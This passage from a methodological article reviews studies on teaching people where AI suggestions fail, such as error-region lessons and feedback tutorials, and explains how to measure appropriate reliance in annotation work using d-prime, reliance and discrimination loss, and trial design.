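It is less clear that teaching the regions helped. The group that got only practice and feedback had nearly an ordinary feedback tutorial, except that its examples were chosen differently. The group with full lessons did 2.2 points better, with an interval of about −1.5 to 5.9. The paper concludes that the full lessons were better because only they differed significantly from no lessons, but this doesn't show that they differed from practice and feedback alone.

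The rules also seem too vague to have helped much. Most of the ten descriptions were some version of city streets and highways in various weather, which could apply to most road photographs. Participants who improved may have learned more from the examples, or from the repeated advice to use or ignore the AI, than from the descriptions.

On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no measurable difference, though the interval of about −5.3 to 4.1 points means a modest benefit is still possible. The researchers point out that GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants and that its explanations often indicated uncertainty. Participants got only about half of the questions right on their own, so even if they knew the AI was weak in a subject, they often would not have had a better answer.

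### Which error regions are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why IntegrAI had failed on the multiple-choice questions. They first asked whether the AI's errors formed patterns worth teaching, and proposed two measures to assess this. Coverage is the share of all errors that fall in a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

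Both measures are easy to calculate for suggested labels. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous abbreviations | 45 | 45 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Drug names | 60 | 340 | 40% | 0.18 |

The drug names account for more errors than the abbreviations, but a rule to distrust them would lead trainees to doubt 340 correct suggestions. The abbreviations are better to teach, because a trainee can catch 45 errors by checking 90 suggestions.

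Stringham and colleagues considered a group of questions worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. They note that a lower threshold may make sense where errors are dangerous. They found groups that met the threshold in the two parts of MMLU they examined, mathematics and health, so a lack of patterns did not explain IntegrAI's failure.

Better models may leave less to teach. The researchers grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required. Five groups met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and contained 37.6% of its errors. Only one group met it for the stronger GPT-4o, and that group contained 11.2% of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are now old, and a builder using a current one may find no group that qualifies, so it is sensible to count the errors before planning lessons around them.

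The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could find the patterns they already knew about. They compared IntegrAI with simply giving GPT-4o all the items a model had got wrong and asking what those items had in common. Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Simple prompting did better in five of seven comparisons, scoring 2.9 to 4.5, while IntegrAI scored 2.4 to 3.1. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important.

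These ratings measure how well a method finds known patterns, but they don't fall when it also reports patterns that don't exist. A builder could use prompting to get candidate rules, then count the right and wrong suggestions among new items that fit each rule. A rule that fails this check should not go into the tutorial.

A description can also be accurate but hard to apply. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. The participants then learned IntegrAI's descriptions and judged the same questions again. Of the 20, 18 predicted the AI's failures better the second time. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

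The effect varied by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. The researchers think people matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A tutorial builder can check for this by asking a few colleagues to sort items using only the description. If the colleagues disagree about which items belong, trainees will disagree too.

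### Showing the rule next to the item

If the software shows a rule at the right moment, people don't have to remember it or decide when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers, who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or classified birds. Some worked alone, some had an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some also saw descriptions of its weaknesses. Each worker labelled 30 items, including ten from two groups on which the AI did much worse. The descriptions appeared next to these ten items and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

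The descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors on items with a description, and they relied on the AI more for the other items, where it was more accurate. The benefit depended on how obvious the errors already were and whether people could correct them. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly. As the IntegrAI researchers point out, the AI models and the descriptions were simulated, so the study doesn't show that a project could find equally clear weaknesses in real software.

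Warning annotators about one kind of error could make them rely too much on suggestions without a warning. In the example with 1,000 suggestions, a warning about ambiguous abbreviations would cover 45 of the 150 errors. The other 105 would be among the 910 suggestions with no warning, so more than one in nine of those would still be wrong. The tutorial should include some of these errors so that trainees don't assume a suggestion without a warning is correct.

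Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and explain when to override the AI and what to do instead. For "dc", a suitable description would be: "The software often reads 'dc' as discharge. If the sentence is about a drug, check whether 'dc' means stopping the drug." This gives the annotator much more information than a low-confidence flag, which the clinicians mostly ignored.

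IntegrAI's advice during the task was less successful. It did not significantly improve traffic-light detection. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was about five points lower with the advice than without it, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The advice included the same kind of vague description as the lessons, so people may have had little reason to follow it.

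### From single decisions to annotation

In all of these experiments, people made one decision about each item, and the researchers chose the items. None of the experiments involved marking spans in a text.

The methods transfer most easily to suggested labels. The builder can treat each suggested label and its sentence as one item, compare the labels with the gold standard, and look for groups with a high error ratio. Contrasting examples should work similarly. But the choice between using and ignoring the AI is too crude for an error region where half the suggestions are right. Annotators can check a suggestion before accepting it, so the rule should usually tell them what to check. The IntegrAI paper mentions this third option, working with the AI's advice, but leaves it for later work.

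After rejecting a suggestion, an annotator also has to find the correct label. In the traffic-light task, knowing that the AI is wrong is enough to know the right answer, but a clinician has to find the right label among more than 400,000. Lessons on where the suggestions fail will therefore help most when annotators can find a better label. Otherwise, the tutorial may also have to teach them how to search.

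The number of rules also matters more in annotation, because an annotator can't check several rules against each of the hundred or more suggestions in a clinical note, as a participant can with a single photograph. A few rules about features that are visible at a glance, such as short abbreviations, are likely to be more useful than a long list.

The methods don't cover omissions, because the model of r(Z, A) starts with a message from the AI. A rule for omissions has to describe what to look for in the text, for example "the software often marks only part of a compound term".

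To find such rules, the builder has to group the concepts in the gold standard rather than the suggestions. Suppose the gold standard has 1,000 concepts, including 150 compound terms, and the software misses 240 concepts in total. If 90 of those are compound terms, a lesson on compound terms would be justified, because the software misses 60% of them and they account for 37.5% of all omissions.

Trainees also need to practise on whole passages, because showing them "decompensated CHF" on its own and asking whether the software has missed anything does the searching for them. A passage should include this term, with only "CHF" marked by the software, and another compound term that the software has marked completely. The feedback can then show the two side by side, and the next passage can test whether trainees find a different compound term without help.

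## Measuring whether a tutorial improved reliance

A trainee who finds another compound term in the next practice passage has probably understood that lesson, but it is harder to tell whether the tutorial has made them better at working with suggestions. Appropriate reliance means knowing which suggestions to doubt, and a trainee who has learned this may get a higher overall score. But the score may also have risen because they know the labelling rules better or because they now doubt every suggestion a little more.

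### What to count

An evaluation needs test texts with gold answers and a log of the software's suggestions and the annotator's actions. Four measures can be calculated directly from that log.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of right suggestions | Right suggestions the annotator accepts ÷ all right suggestions |
| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | Wrong suggestions the annotator accepts ÷ all wrong suggestions |
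| Recall on unsuggested items | Gold items without a suggestion that the annotator marks ÷ all gold items without a suggestion |
| Final accuracy | Items with a correct final label ÷ all items |

An overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether annotators accept the correct suggestions and reject the wrong ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one possible sign of excessive reliance. An annotator who accepts 80 of 100 suggestions from software that is 80% accurate would not show this sign. But if they chose the 80 at random, they would accept about 16 of the 20 wrong suggestions.

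An evaluator who measures recall on unsuggested items needs a comparison group that annotates the same texts without suggestions, because the concepts the software misses may be hard for anyone to spot. The evaluator should also report span precision, as with the tutorial's own score.

The natural comparisons for final accuracy are the annotator working alone and the software working alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count reliance as appropriate only if the person does better with the AI's advice than either does alone:

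accuracy with suggestions > the higher of (annotator's accuracy alone, software's accuracy alone)

This tests whether the combination is worthwhile, but annotators may already pass it before any training.

A tutorial can also be compared with a more demanding alternative, in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person settles their disagreements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used data from ten earlier sets of decisions to work out how accurate this would have been. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases, so it costs more, but a project that already pays for double annotation could use it as a benchmark.

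### Stricter, or better at spotting errors

Suppose a test has 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong. When annotators reject a suggestion, they choose the correct label 80% of the time. Before training, they accept 95% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones. The table compares this baseline with the results of two imaginary tutorials, X and Y.

| | Before training | After tutorial X | After tutorial Y |
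|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct labels after rejecting a right suggestion | 3.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Correct labels after rejecting a wrong suggestion | 9.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Final accuracy | 88.8% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| d-prime | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.49 |

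Final accuracy is the sum of the accepted right suggestions and the two kinds of correct relabelling. Before training, for example, it is 76 + 3.2 + 9.6 = 88.8.

Both tutorials halve the acceptance of wrong suggestions and raise accuracy. But annotators who took tutorial X also reject three times as many correct suggestions as before. The evaluator can calculate d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory, to find out whether these annotators have become better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues also apply signal detection theory to AI advice.

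The theory assumes that each suggestion looks more or less convincing to the annotator, who accepts it if it looks convincing enough. Right suggestions look more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow normal curves with the same spread, d-prime is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the annotator can't tell right from wrong at all. The formula is:

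d-prime = z(acceptance of right suggestions) − z(acceptance of wrong suggestions)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Spreadsheets have a function for it. The steps are:

- Before training: z(0.95) − z(0.40) = 1.645 − (−0.253) = 1.90
- Tutorial X: z(0.85) − z(0.20) = 1.036 − (−0.842) = 1.88
- Tutorial Y: z(0.95) − z(0.20) = 1.645 − (−0.842) = 2.49

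After tutorial X, annotators are more reluctant to accept suggestions, but they are no better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. A warning to be careful might have had the same effect. After tutorial Y, they catch more errors without rejecting more correct suggestions, so they have learned something about which suggestions to doubt.

Tutorial X still raises accuracy because annotators correctly relabel 80% of the items they reject. They reject eight more right suggestions than before training and lose 1.6 correct labels (8 × 0.2), but they also reject four more wrong ones and gain 3.2 (4 × 0.8). Tutorial X would raise accuracy only if annotators relabelled more than two-thirds of rejected items correctly. At 60%, it would lower accuracy by 0.8 points. It also increases the number of items annotators relabel to 28, compared with 16 before training and 20 after tutorial Y.

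*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a test of three interventions for people using language models. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some configurations but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi had 175 adults compare crowd sizes and tell similar animals apart with recommendations from real models. Information about a model's training data, design, performance and individual predictions made people follow its recommendations more, whether they were right or wrong.

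D-prime can't be computed when an annotator accepts all or none of the suggestions in a group, because z is then infinite. A common remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses, is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. Someone who accepts none of five wrong suggestions then gets a rate of 0.5/6, or 8.3%, instead of zero. The normal curves are also an assumption, which one pair of acceptance rates can't test, so an evaluator should always report both rates next to d-prime.

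### Starting from the annotator's own answer

A higher d-prime may mean that annotators have learned more medicine rather than more about the software, because people who know more medicine also reject more wrong labels. When an annotator accepts a correct label, the log can't show whether the suggestion changed their mind or matched what they would have chosen anyway.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. Their two measures use only cases in which exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, was right:

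relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose again that 80 of 100 suggestions are right and that trainees working alone are also right 80% of the time. In 64 cases, the trainee's first answer and the suggestion are both right, and in 4 both give the same wrong label. In 16 cases only the suggestion is right, and in another 16 only the trainee's answer is. Two trainees might handle these 32 disagreements as follows.

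| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Suggestions followed in disagreements | 24 of 32 (75%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Final accuracy | 84% | 84% |

They are equally accurate, but trainee A gives way too easily and trainee B holds on to too many wrong answers.

Asking for a first answer may, however, make people more inclined to stick to it. In Berger and colleagues' data, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice in only 34% of cases, while people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 80%. That looks like under-reliance, whereas the clinicians who opened notes with labels already filled in accepted nearly all the correct ones. The tasks were very different, so whether people answered before seeing the suggestion may explain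 only part of the contrast.

Collecting first answers is a bigger problem with pre-annotation, because annotators would have to annotate the whole text before the boxes appear. This unaided search would remove the conditions in which people overlook concepts that the system didn't suggest. Evaluations of pre-annotation tutorials should therefore use acceptance rates and recall in the normal interface as their main results. First answers suit label recommendation better, and an evaluator could collect them there for part of the test.

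### Separating reliance from discrimination

Trainees A and B need different help, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the difference. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then measures how much accuracy the person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much by following it in the wrong cases.

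The calculation needs four scores. The first is the baseline, the higher of the scores from always using the person's answer and always using the AI's, which is 80 here. The second is the benchmark, the score an ideal decision-maker could get by choosing between the two answers case by case. If they always knew which answer was right, they would score 96, because only the four shared errors would remain. The third is the trainee's own score, which was 84 for both trainees. The fourth is the highest score an ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the trainee did.

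Trainee A followed 24 suggestions. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow 24 would choose all 16 right ones and eight wrong ones, and score 88. Trainee B followed 16, and an ideal decision-maker would choose exactly the 16 right ones and score 96. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 16 here:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the trainee's reliance level) ÷ gap

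discrimination loss = (best score at that level − actual score) ÷ gap

| | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | (96 − 88) ÷ 16 = 0.50 | (96 − 96) ÷ 16 = 0 |
| Discrimination loss | (88 − 84) ÷ 16 = 0.25 | (96 − 84) ÷ 16 = 0.75 |

Most of trainee A's loss comes from following the software too often, so learning its overall error rate might help. Trainee B follows it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, and would gain more from learning which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong.

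Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the advice somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions. If the researchers had looked only at over-reliance, they might have focused on lowering people's general trust in the AI.

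A second reanalysis covered predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is more evidence that asking for a first answer affects the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Someone who follows all 32 suggestions has no discrimination loss, because an ideal decision-maker who had to follow all of them could do no better. A tutorial that makes such a person more selective will raise their discrimination loss even if it also raises their accuracy. The benchmark of 96 is also generous, since some errors give no visible sign. If a certain kind of label is right 95% of the time and nothing distinguishes the other 5%, accepting a wrong one does not show bad judgement. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious benchmark, based on groups of similar cases. Their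 framework covers only a choice between two answers, whereas an annotator who rejects a suggestion may pick a third label they had not considered before.

### What other researchers measure, and why trust ratings fall short

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten judged reliance by the final decisions alone and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two also considered whether the AI's influence helped or harmed people when the person and the AI both started out right or both started out wrong. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so a number of studies would not have detected the damage that tutorial X does.

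Even measures with the same name can have different denominators. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements with the AI. For trainee A, that is 10 out of 32, or 31%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides by only the disagreements in which the AI is wrong, which gives 10 out of 16, or 63%. Anyone comparing a tutorial with published results has to check which denominator the researchers used.

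In most of the reviewed experiments, participants also gave their impressions, such as how much they trusted the AI. Such ratings can reveal little, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. In that experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice either alone or with the influential words highlighted. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed.

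A trust rating would not show whether a tutorial improved reliance, even if people reported their trust perfectly, because it gives one number for all suggestions. After tutorial Y, people doubt more of the wrong suggestions and trust the right ones as much as before. Their overall trust might fall a little, but it might also fall after tutorial X, so the ratings could not show which tutorial was better. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behaved as they did, for example whether they noticed the confidence flags.

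### A trial that separates two kinds of learning

A before-and-after comparison can't show that a tutorial worked, because people also improve with practice. The evaluator needs a control group, which the clinical study lacked. A group with no training is a poor control, since the tutorial group's extra practice could explain any difference. A better design gives everyone the same instructions and practice time, and randomly assigns whether they get feedback and whether they see the automated suggestions during practice.

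Three practice conditions are essential: suggestions without feedback, feedback without suggestions, and both together, which is the full tutorial. A fourth condition, with neither, makes the results easier to interpret. After practice, everyone annotates some new texts with suggestions and some without. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works, and they assume that every group accepts 95% of correct suggestions.

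| Practice condition | Accuracy when working alone | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions off, no feedback | 76% | 44% |
| Suggestions on, no feedback | 76% | 40% |
| Suggestions off, feedback | 82% | 32% |
| Suggestions on, feedback | 82% | 20% |

Among people who practise with suggestions, feedback lowers the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 40% to 20%. This is the effect of feedback in the working interface, but it combines the effects of knowing the task better and knowing the software better.

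Among annotators who get feedback, practising with the suggestions lowers acceptance from 32% to 20%. Better knowledge of the task is an unlikely explanation, since those who practised with the suggestions and those who didn't are equally accurate when working alone. Without feedback, the same practice lowers acceptance from 44% to 40%, so four of the 12 points could come from simply having seen the suggestions. The other eight points come from what feedback teaches people about the software.

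The evaluator can't split the 12 points in this way with only the three essential conditions. The drop from 40% to 32% doesn't isolate the effect of task feedback, because those two groups also differ in exposure to suggestions. The fourth group shows that task feedback alone lowers acceptance by 12 points, from 44% to 32%.

The eight-point estimate is less precise than the others because it combines results from four groups instead of two. To estimate it as precisely as a difference between two groups, the trial needs twice as many people in each group.

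When everyone practises for the same amount of time, some people complete more texts than others, because reading feedback takes time and pre-annotated texts can go faster. Equal practice time is the right compromise for a builder who has half an hour per annotator, as long as the evaluator reports how many texts each group completed. The evaluator should also test everyone who started the training, including people who would normally fail the tutorial, so that the effect of removing weak annotators isn't mistaken for an effect of the training.

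### What the test should contain, and when to give it

The test texts must be new to all the annotators and should come from documents not used in the tutorial, because names and abbreviations recur within a document. The test should include new examples of the failures that the tutorial taught, correct suggestions that resemble those failures, and failures of a type that the tutorial didn't cover. The evaluator should report results for each of these three types of case separately.

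If annotators catch more of the failures they were taught and still accept correct suggestions that look similar, they have learned to tell the two apart. If they also reject the similar correct suggestions, they have learned too broad a rule. If they accept fewer errors and reject more correct suggestions of every type, that would suggest they have become stricter in general, as with tutorial X. Testing them on unfamiliar failures also shows whether they have stopped checking suggestions that the tutorial didn't warn them about.

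In the study by Suresh and colleagues, half of the wrong recommendations had a visible warning sign, such as a blurred photograph or nearly equal probabilities for both answers, and the other half looked normal. This distinction is also worth copying, because a tutorial on reading warning signs can only be expected to help with errors that have them.

A test straight after practice shows what people remember that day, and a second test a few weeks later shows whether it lasts. The second test needs new texts of similar difficulty. Half of the participants should take the two sets of texts in the opposite order, so that an easier set doesn't look like progress. Annotators who work on the project between the tests will keep learning from it, so the control groups must do the same work. Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments measure isolated interactions and that changes in reliance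 over time have been little studied.

### Why a few wrong suggestions are not enough

Suresh and colleagues showed each person only two wrong recommendations per condition in each task, so one person's rate of accepting wrong recommendations could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

More participants make up for this in a comparison of groups, but not as fast as the number of decisions suggests. If 100 annotators each see 20 wrong suggestions, the trial has 2,000 decisions, but they are clustered: a careless annotator contributes 20 careless ones. The effective number of independent decisions is:

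all decisions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between people. If annotators accept 30% of wrong suggestions on average and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, ρ is about 0.11. The 2,000 decisions then carry about as much information as 650 independent ones, and ignoring this makes confidence intervals much too narrow. The easiest solution is to calculate one rate per person and compare the group averages.

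Under the same assumptions, a trial needs about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups if each person sees two wrong suggestions. It needs about 95 per group with five wrong suggestions, 50 with 20 and 43 with 40. Increasing the number of wrong suggestions from five to 20 therefore nearly halves the number of people to recruit, but there is little further reduction beyond 20.

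Decisions also cluster by item, because some wrong labels look right to almost everyone. If all participants see the same 20 wrong suggestions, the trial measures how the tutorial affects decisions about those 20, and a different selection could give another result. Randomly assigning several test sets within each group reduces this risk. A mixed-effects model can then account for differences between items as well as between people.

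Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need even longer tests because they leave out every case where the participant's first answer and the advice agree. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 reviews. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they chose eight reviews it got wrong so that there would be enough errors to study. Participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time, which left roughly four usable cases per person for each measure.

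Choosing extra errors in this way makes a test shorter but, as in the tutorial itself, may make people too suspicious. Giving no feedback during the test makes this less likely. The evaluator can then estimate accuracy on the job by weighting the acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions by how often the software produces each. If there is time for 100 suggestions per person, it is safer to keep the proportions realistic, since software that is 80% accurate already provides 20 wrong ones.

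## What controlled studies of training found

Several research teams have trained people and then measured how they worked with AI advice. The results are mixed, and none of the trials involved marking spans in a text. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave people feedback on their answers to logic questions. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people look for mistakes in an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, taught people the patterns a model uses to spot fake hotel reviews. Chiang and Yin gave general lessons about machine learning, and Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a workshop on chatbots for schoolchildren. The last three rows of the table cover the lessons on error regions. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

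| Study | Task and participants | Training | Comparison | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, tutorial | Logic questions, 249 online participants | Four questions with feedback on the person's answers | Same questions without feedback | No clear change | Possibly more | No clear change |
| He and colleagues, debugging | Fake hotel reviews, 234 online participants | Eight reviews with feedback on the AI's verdicts | Same reviews without feedback | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
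| Lai and colleagues | Fake hotel reviews, three experiments with 480 crowdworkers each | Guidelines, ten examples or both | No training | – | – | Modest gain |
| Chiang and Yin, literacy lesson | – | Basics of machine learning | – | Less among people good at the task | – | – |
| Chiang and Yin, unfamiliar data | – | Short session on where models do worse | – | Less on unfamiliar data | – | – |
| Clerc and colleagues | Science problems with a chatbot, 116 pupils | Two-hour workshop | No workshop | Fewer poor prompts accepted | No clear change | Modest gain |
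| Exemplar lessons | Questions about Wikipedia passages, 150 crowdworkers | Nine examples with contrasts | No teaching | – | – | No clear change |
| IntegrAI lessons | Traffic lights, 50 people per group | Practice, feedback and rules | No lessons | – | – | Gain of 5.4 points |
| IntegrAI lessons | Multiple-choice questions | Practice, feedback and rules | No lessons | – | – | No clear change |

### Feedback on people's own answers

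The logic experiment comes closest to a feedback tutorial. Participants read short arguments and answered a multiple-choice question about each one. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Everyone answered six questions, then four practice questions, then six more. After each practice question, the tutorial group saw the right answer and, if they had got it wrong, read why the right answer was better than theirs. The control group answered the same practice questions without feedback. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six and on two of the four practice questions.

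The study by He and colleagues aimed to correct overconfidence. After each set of six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. In the first set, the 101 people who overestimated their score got 45% right and switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements. People who estimated their score correctly got 61% right and switched in 53%. The researchers connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill overestimate themselves because they also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Someone who thinks they are better at logic than the AI will tend to ignore its advice, even when it is right.

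The tutorial seemed to help these people and harm those who had underestimated themselves.

| | Overestimated themselves: before | After | Underestimated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Changed a wrong answer to match right advice | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

All three declines among the underestimators were statistically significant, but the improvements among the overestimators did not meet the researchers' strict threshold. The researchers suggest that overestimators saw their own mistakes and started to take the AI more seriously. Underestimators discovered that they were better than they had thought and saw the AI get two of four questions wrong. They may then have felt superior to it or lost confidence in it.

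That explanation fits only part of the table. People who feel superior to the AI should follow less of its correct advice but keep more of their own correct answers, and the underestimators kept far fewer. The overestimators gave in to wrong advice less often, although people who have become humbler should give in more.

Luck is a simpler explanation. Someone who can answer 57% of such questions will often score 20 percentage points higher or lower on a set of six, since the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 6) ≈ 0.20. Actual scores in the first set varied by about that much. People who had a bad run were more likely to have overestimated their score, and people who had a good run to have underestimated it. In the second set, both groups' scores would move back towards the average even without a tutorial. So would both reliance measures, because a bad run means handling both right and wrong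 advice badly.

The researchers also report that improved self-assessment accounted for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. But they calculated self-assessment as the estimated score minus the actual score, so a higher actual score changes it even if the estimate stays the same. Suppose someone estimates four right answers both times, but gets two right the first time and four the second. They no longer overestimate themselves, although their estimate hasn't changed.

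The comparison with the control group also suggests that the tutorial did little. In *Knowing Better Than the AI*, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis on the same experiment, Kuiper (2022) looked at everyone who had misjudged their first score, comparing the 87 who had the tutorial with the 86 who didn't. The average error in people's estimates shrank by 0.53 questions with the tutorial and 0.47 without it. She found no significant gain in appropriate reliance either. In the second set, the tutorial group changed a wrong answer to match right advice in 40% of cases, compared with 52% for the control group. The tutorial group kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 42% of cases, compared with 40% for the control group.

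The first of these differences was not significant at her threshold of 0.0125 (p = 0.044). If it is real, the tutorial made people more reluctant to take advice without making them better at recognising wrong advice. People who'd had the tutorial also trusted the AI less at the end, rating it 3.0 out of 5 instead of 3.3, and that difference was significant.

This comparison has weaknesses too. The team ran the conditions one after another, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each. The AI also gave only two wrong answers in each set. Based on the standard deviations in the thesis, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference in keeping right answers is roughly −12 to 16 points, so the effect could be a useful benefit or real harm.

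The experiment gives reason to expect little from an annotation tutorial with only four practice items. It is weaker evidence about tutorials with dozens of suggestions. It also gives little support for adjusting a tutorial to people's self-ratings, at least when those ratings depend on six answers.

### Feedback on the AI's answers

The debugging experiment, also from Delft, focused on the AI rather than the person. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or came from someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They answered alone first, then saw the AI's prediction and the ten words that had influenced it most. Colours showed whether each word pointed towards a genuine or a fake review.

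After ten reviews, three of the four groups debugged the AI on eight more. They marked whether its verdict was right and changed the colours of words they thought it had misread. Feedback then showed them whether the verdict was right and which words they should have changed. The control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten.

In the groups that debugged the AI, final accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, a statistically significant drop. Participants changed a wrong answer to match correct advice in 30% of cases, down from 38%, and kept a correct answer despite wrong advice in 61%, down from 64%. But He and colleagues found no significant differences when they compared the changes in reliance and accuracy across all four groups, including the control group. Sessions took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so people may have been tired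 when they reached the second set.

The researchers suggest that people relied on the AI less because they had seen its weaknesses early. It was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the debugging phase, compared with two in ten during the other two sets. But participants already underestimated its accuracy. After the first set, they guessed that it had been right on about six reviews out of ten, when it had been right on eight. Their guesses after the second set were almost the same. They needed to learn that the AI was better than they thought, and they were unlikely to learn that from a phase in which half its verdicts were wrong.

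Much of the feedback was also about single words, such as a message explaining that "Hotel" usually isn't evidence for either answer. Knowing this may help someone interpret the coloured words, but not identify which reviews the AI is likely to get wrong. Feedback in an annotation tutorial would have the same weakness if it explained how the software calculates confidence scores without showing which labels to check.

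The order of the debugging reviews made no significant difference. Leaving out anyone who had accepted every verdict, 14 of the 60 people who saw the AI at its best first later scored at least 80%, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw it at its worst first and 11 of the 57 in the control group. The researchers see partial support for starting with good examples, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

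The clinicians who labelled hospital notes accepted nearly all correct pre-annotations but also too many wrong ones, whereas these participants rejected most of the good advice they disagreed with. Showing many failures makes more sense for people like the clinicians. Before designing the tutorial, a builder can find out which problem a group has by logging how a few people handle right and wrong suggestions.

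### Teaching people what the model has learned

Lai and colleagues instead wanted to teach people the patterns that they miss but models can find. In their collection of Chicago hotel reviews, for instance, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

The researchers registered their hypotheses before running three experiments. In the first, groups of 80 crowdworkers read guidelines, worked through ten examples, did both or had no training. For each example, they judged a review and then saw the right answer, the model's verdict and the words most important to the model. Afterwards they judged 20 new reviews without the model's help. All the trained groups were more accurate than the untrained one, at around 60%, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines alone and for randomly chosen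 examples. Two algorithms that picked examples to cover or repeat the model's most important words did no better than random choice.

Everyone in the second experiment had the tutorial, so that experiment can't show what the training added. The third experiment is the most relevant to work with suggestions. Half of the participants had the training, and everyone saw the model's important words highlighted while judging new reviews. Training raised accuracy with all three methods the researchers tried for choosing those words, and it explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

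This is good evidence that a short tutorial can improve work with automated help. It doesn't show that people relied on the help more appropriately, because the main outcome was accuracy. The model also happened to get all ten examples right, so trainees never saw it fail.

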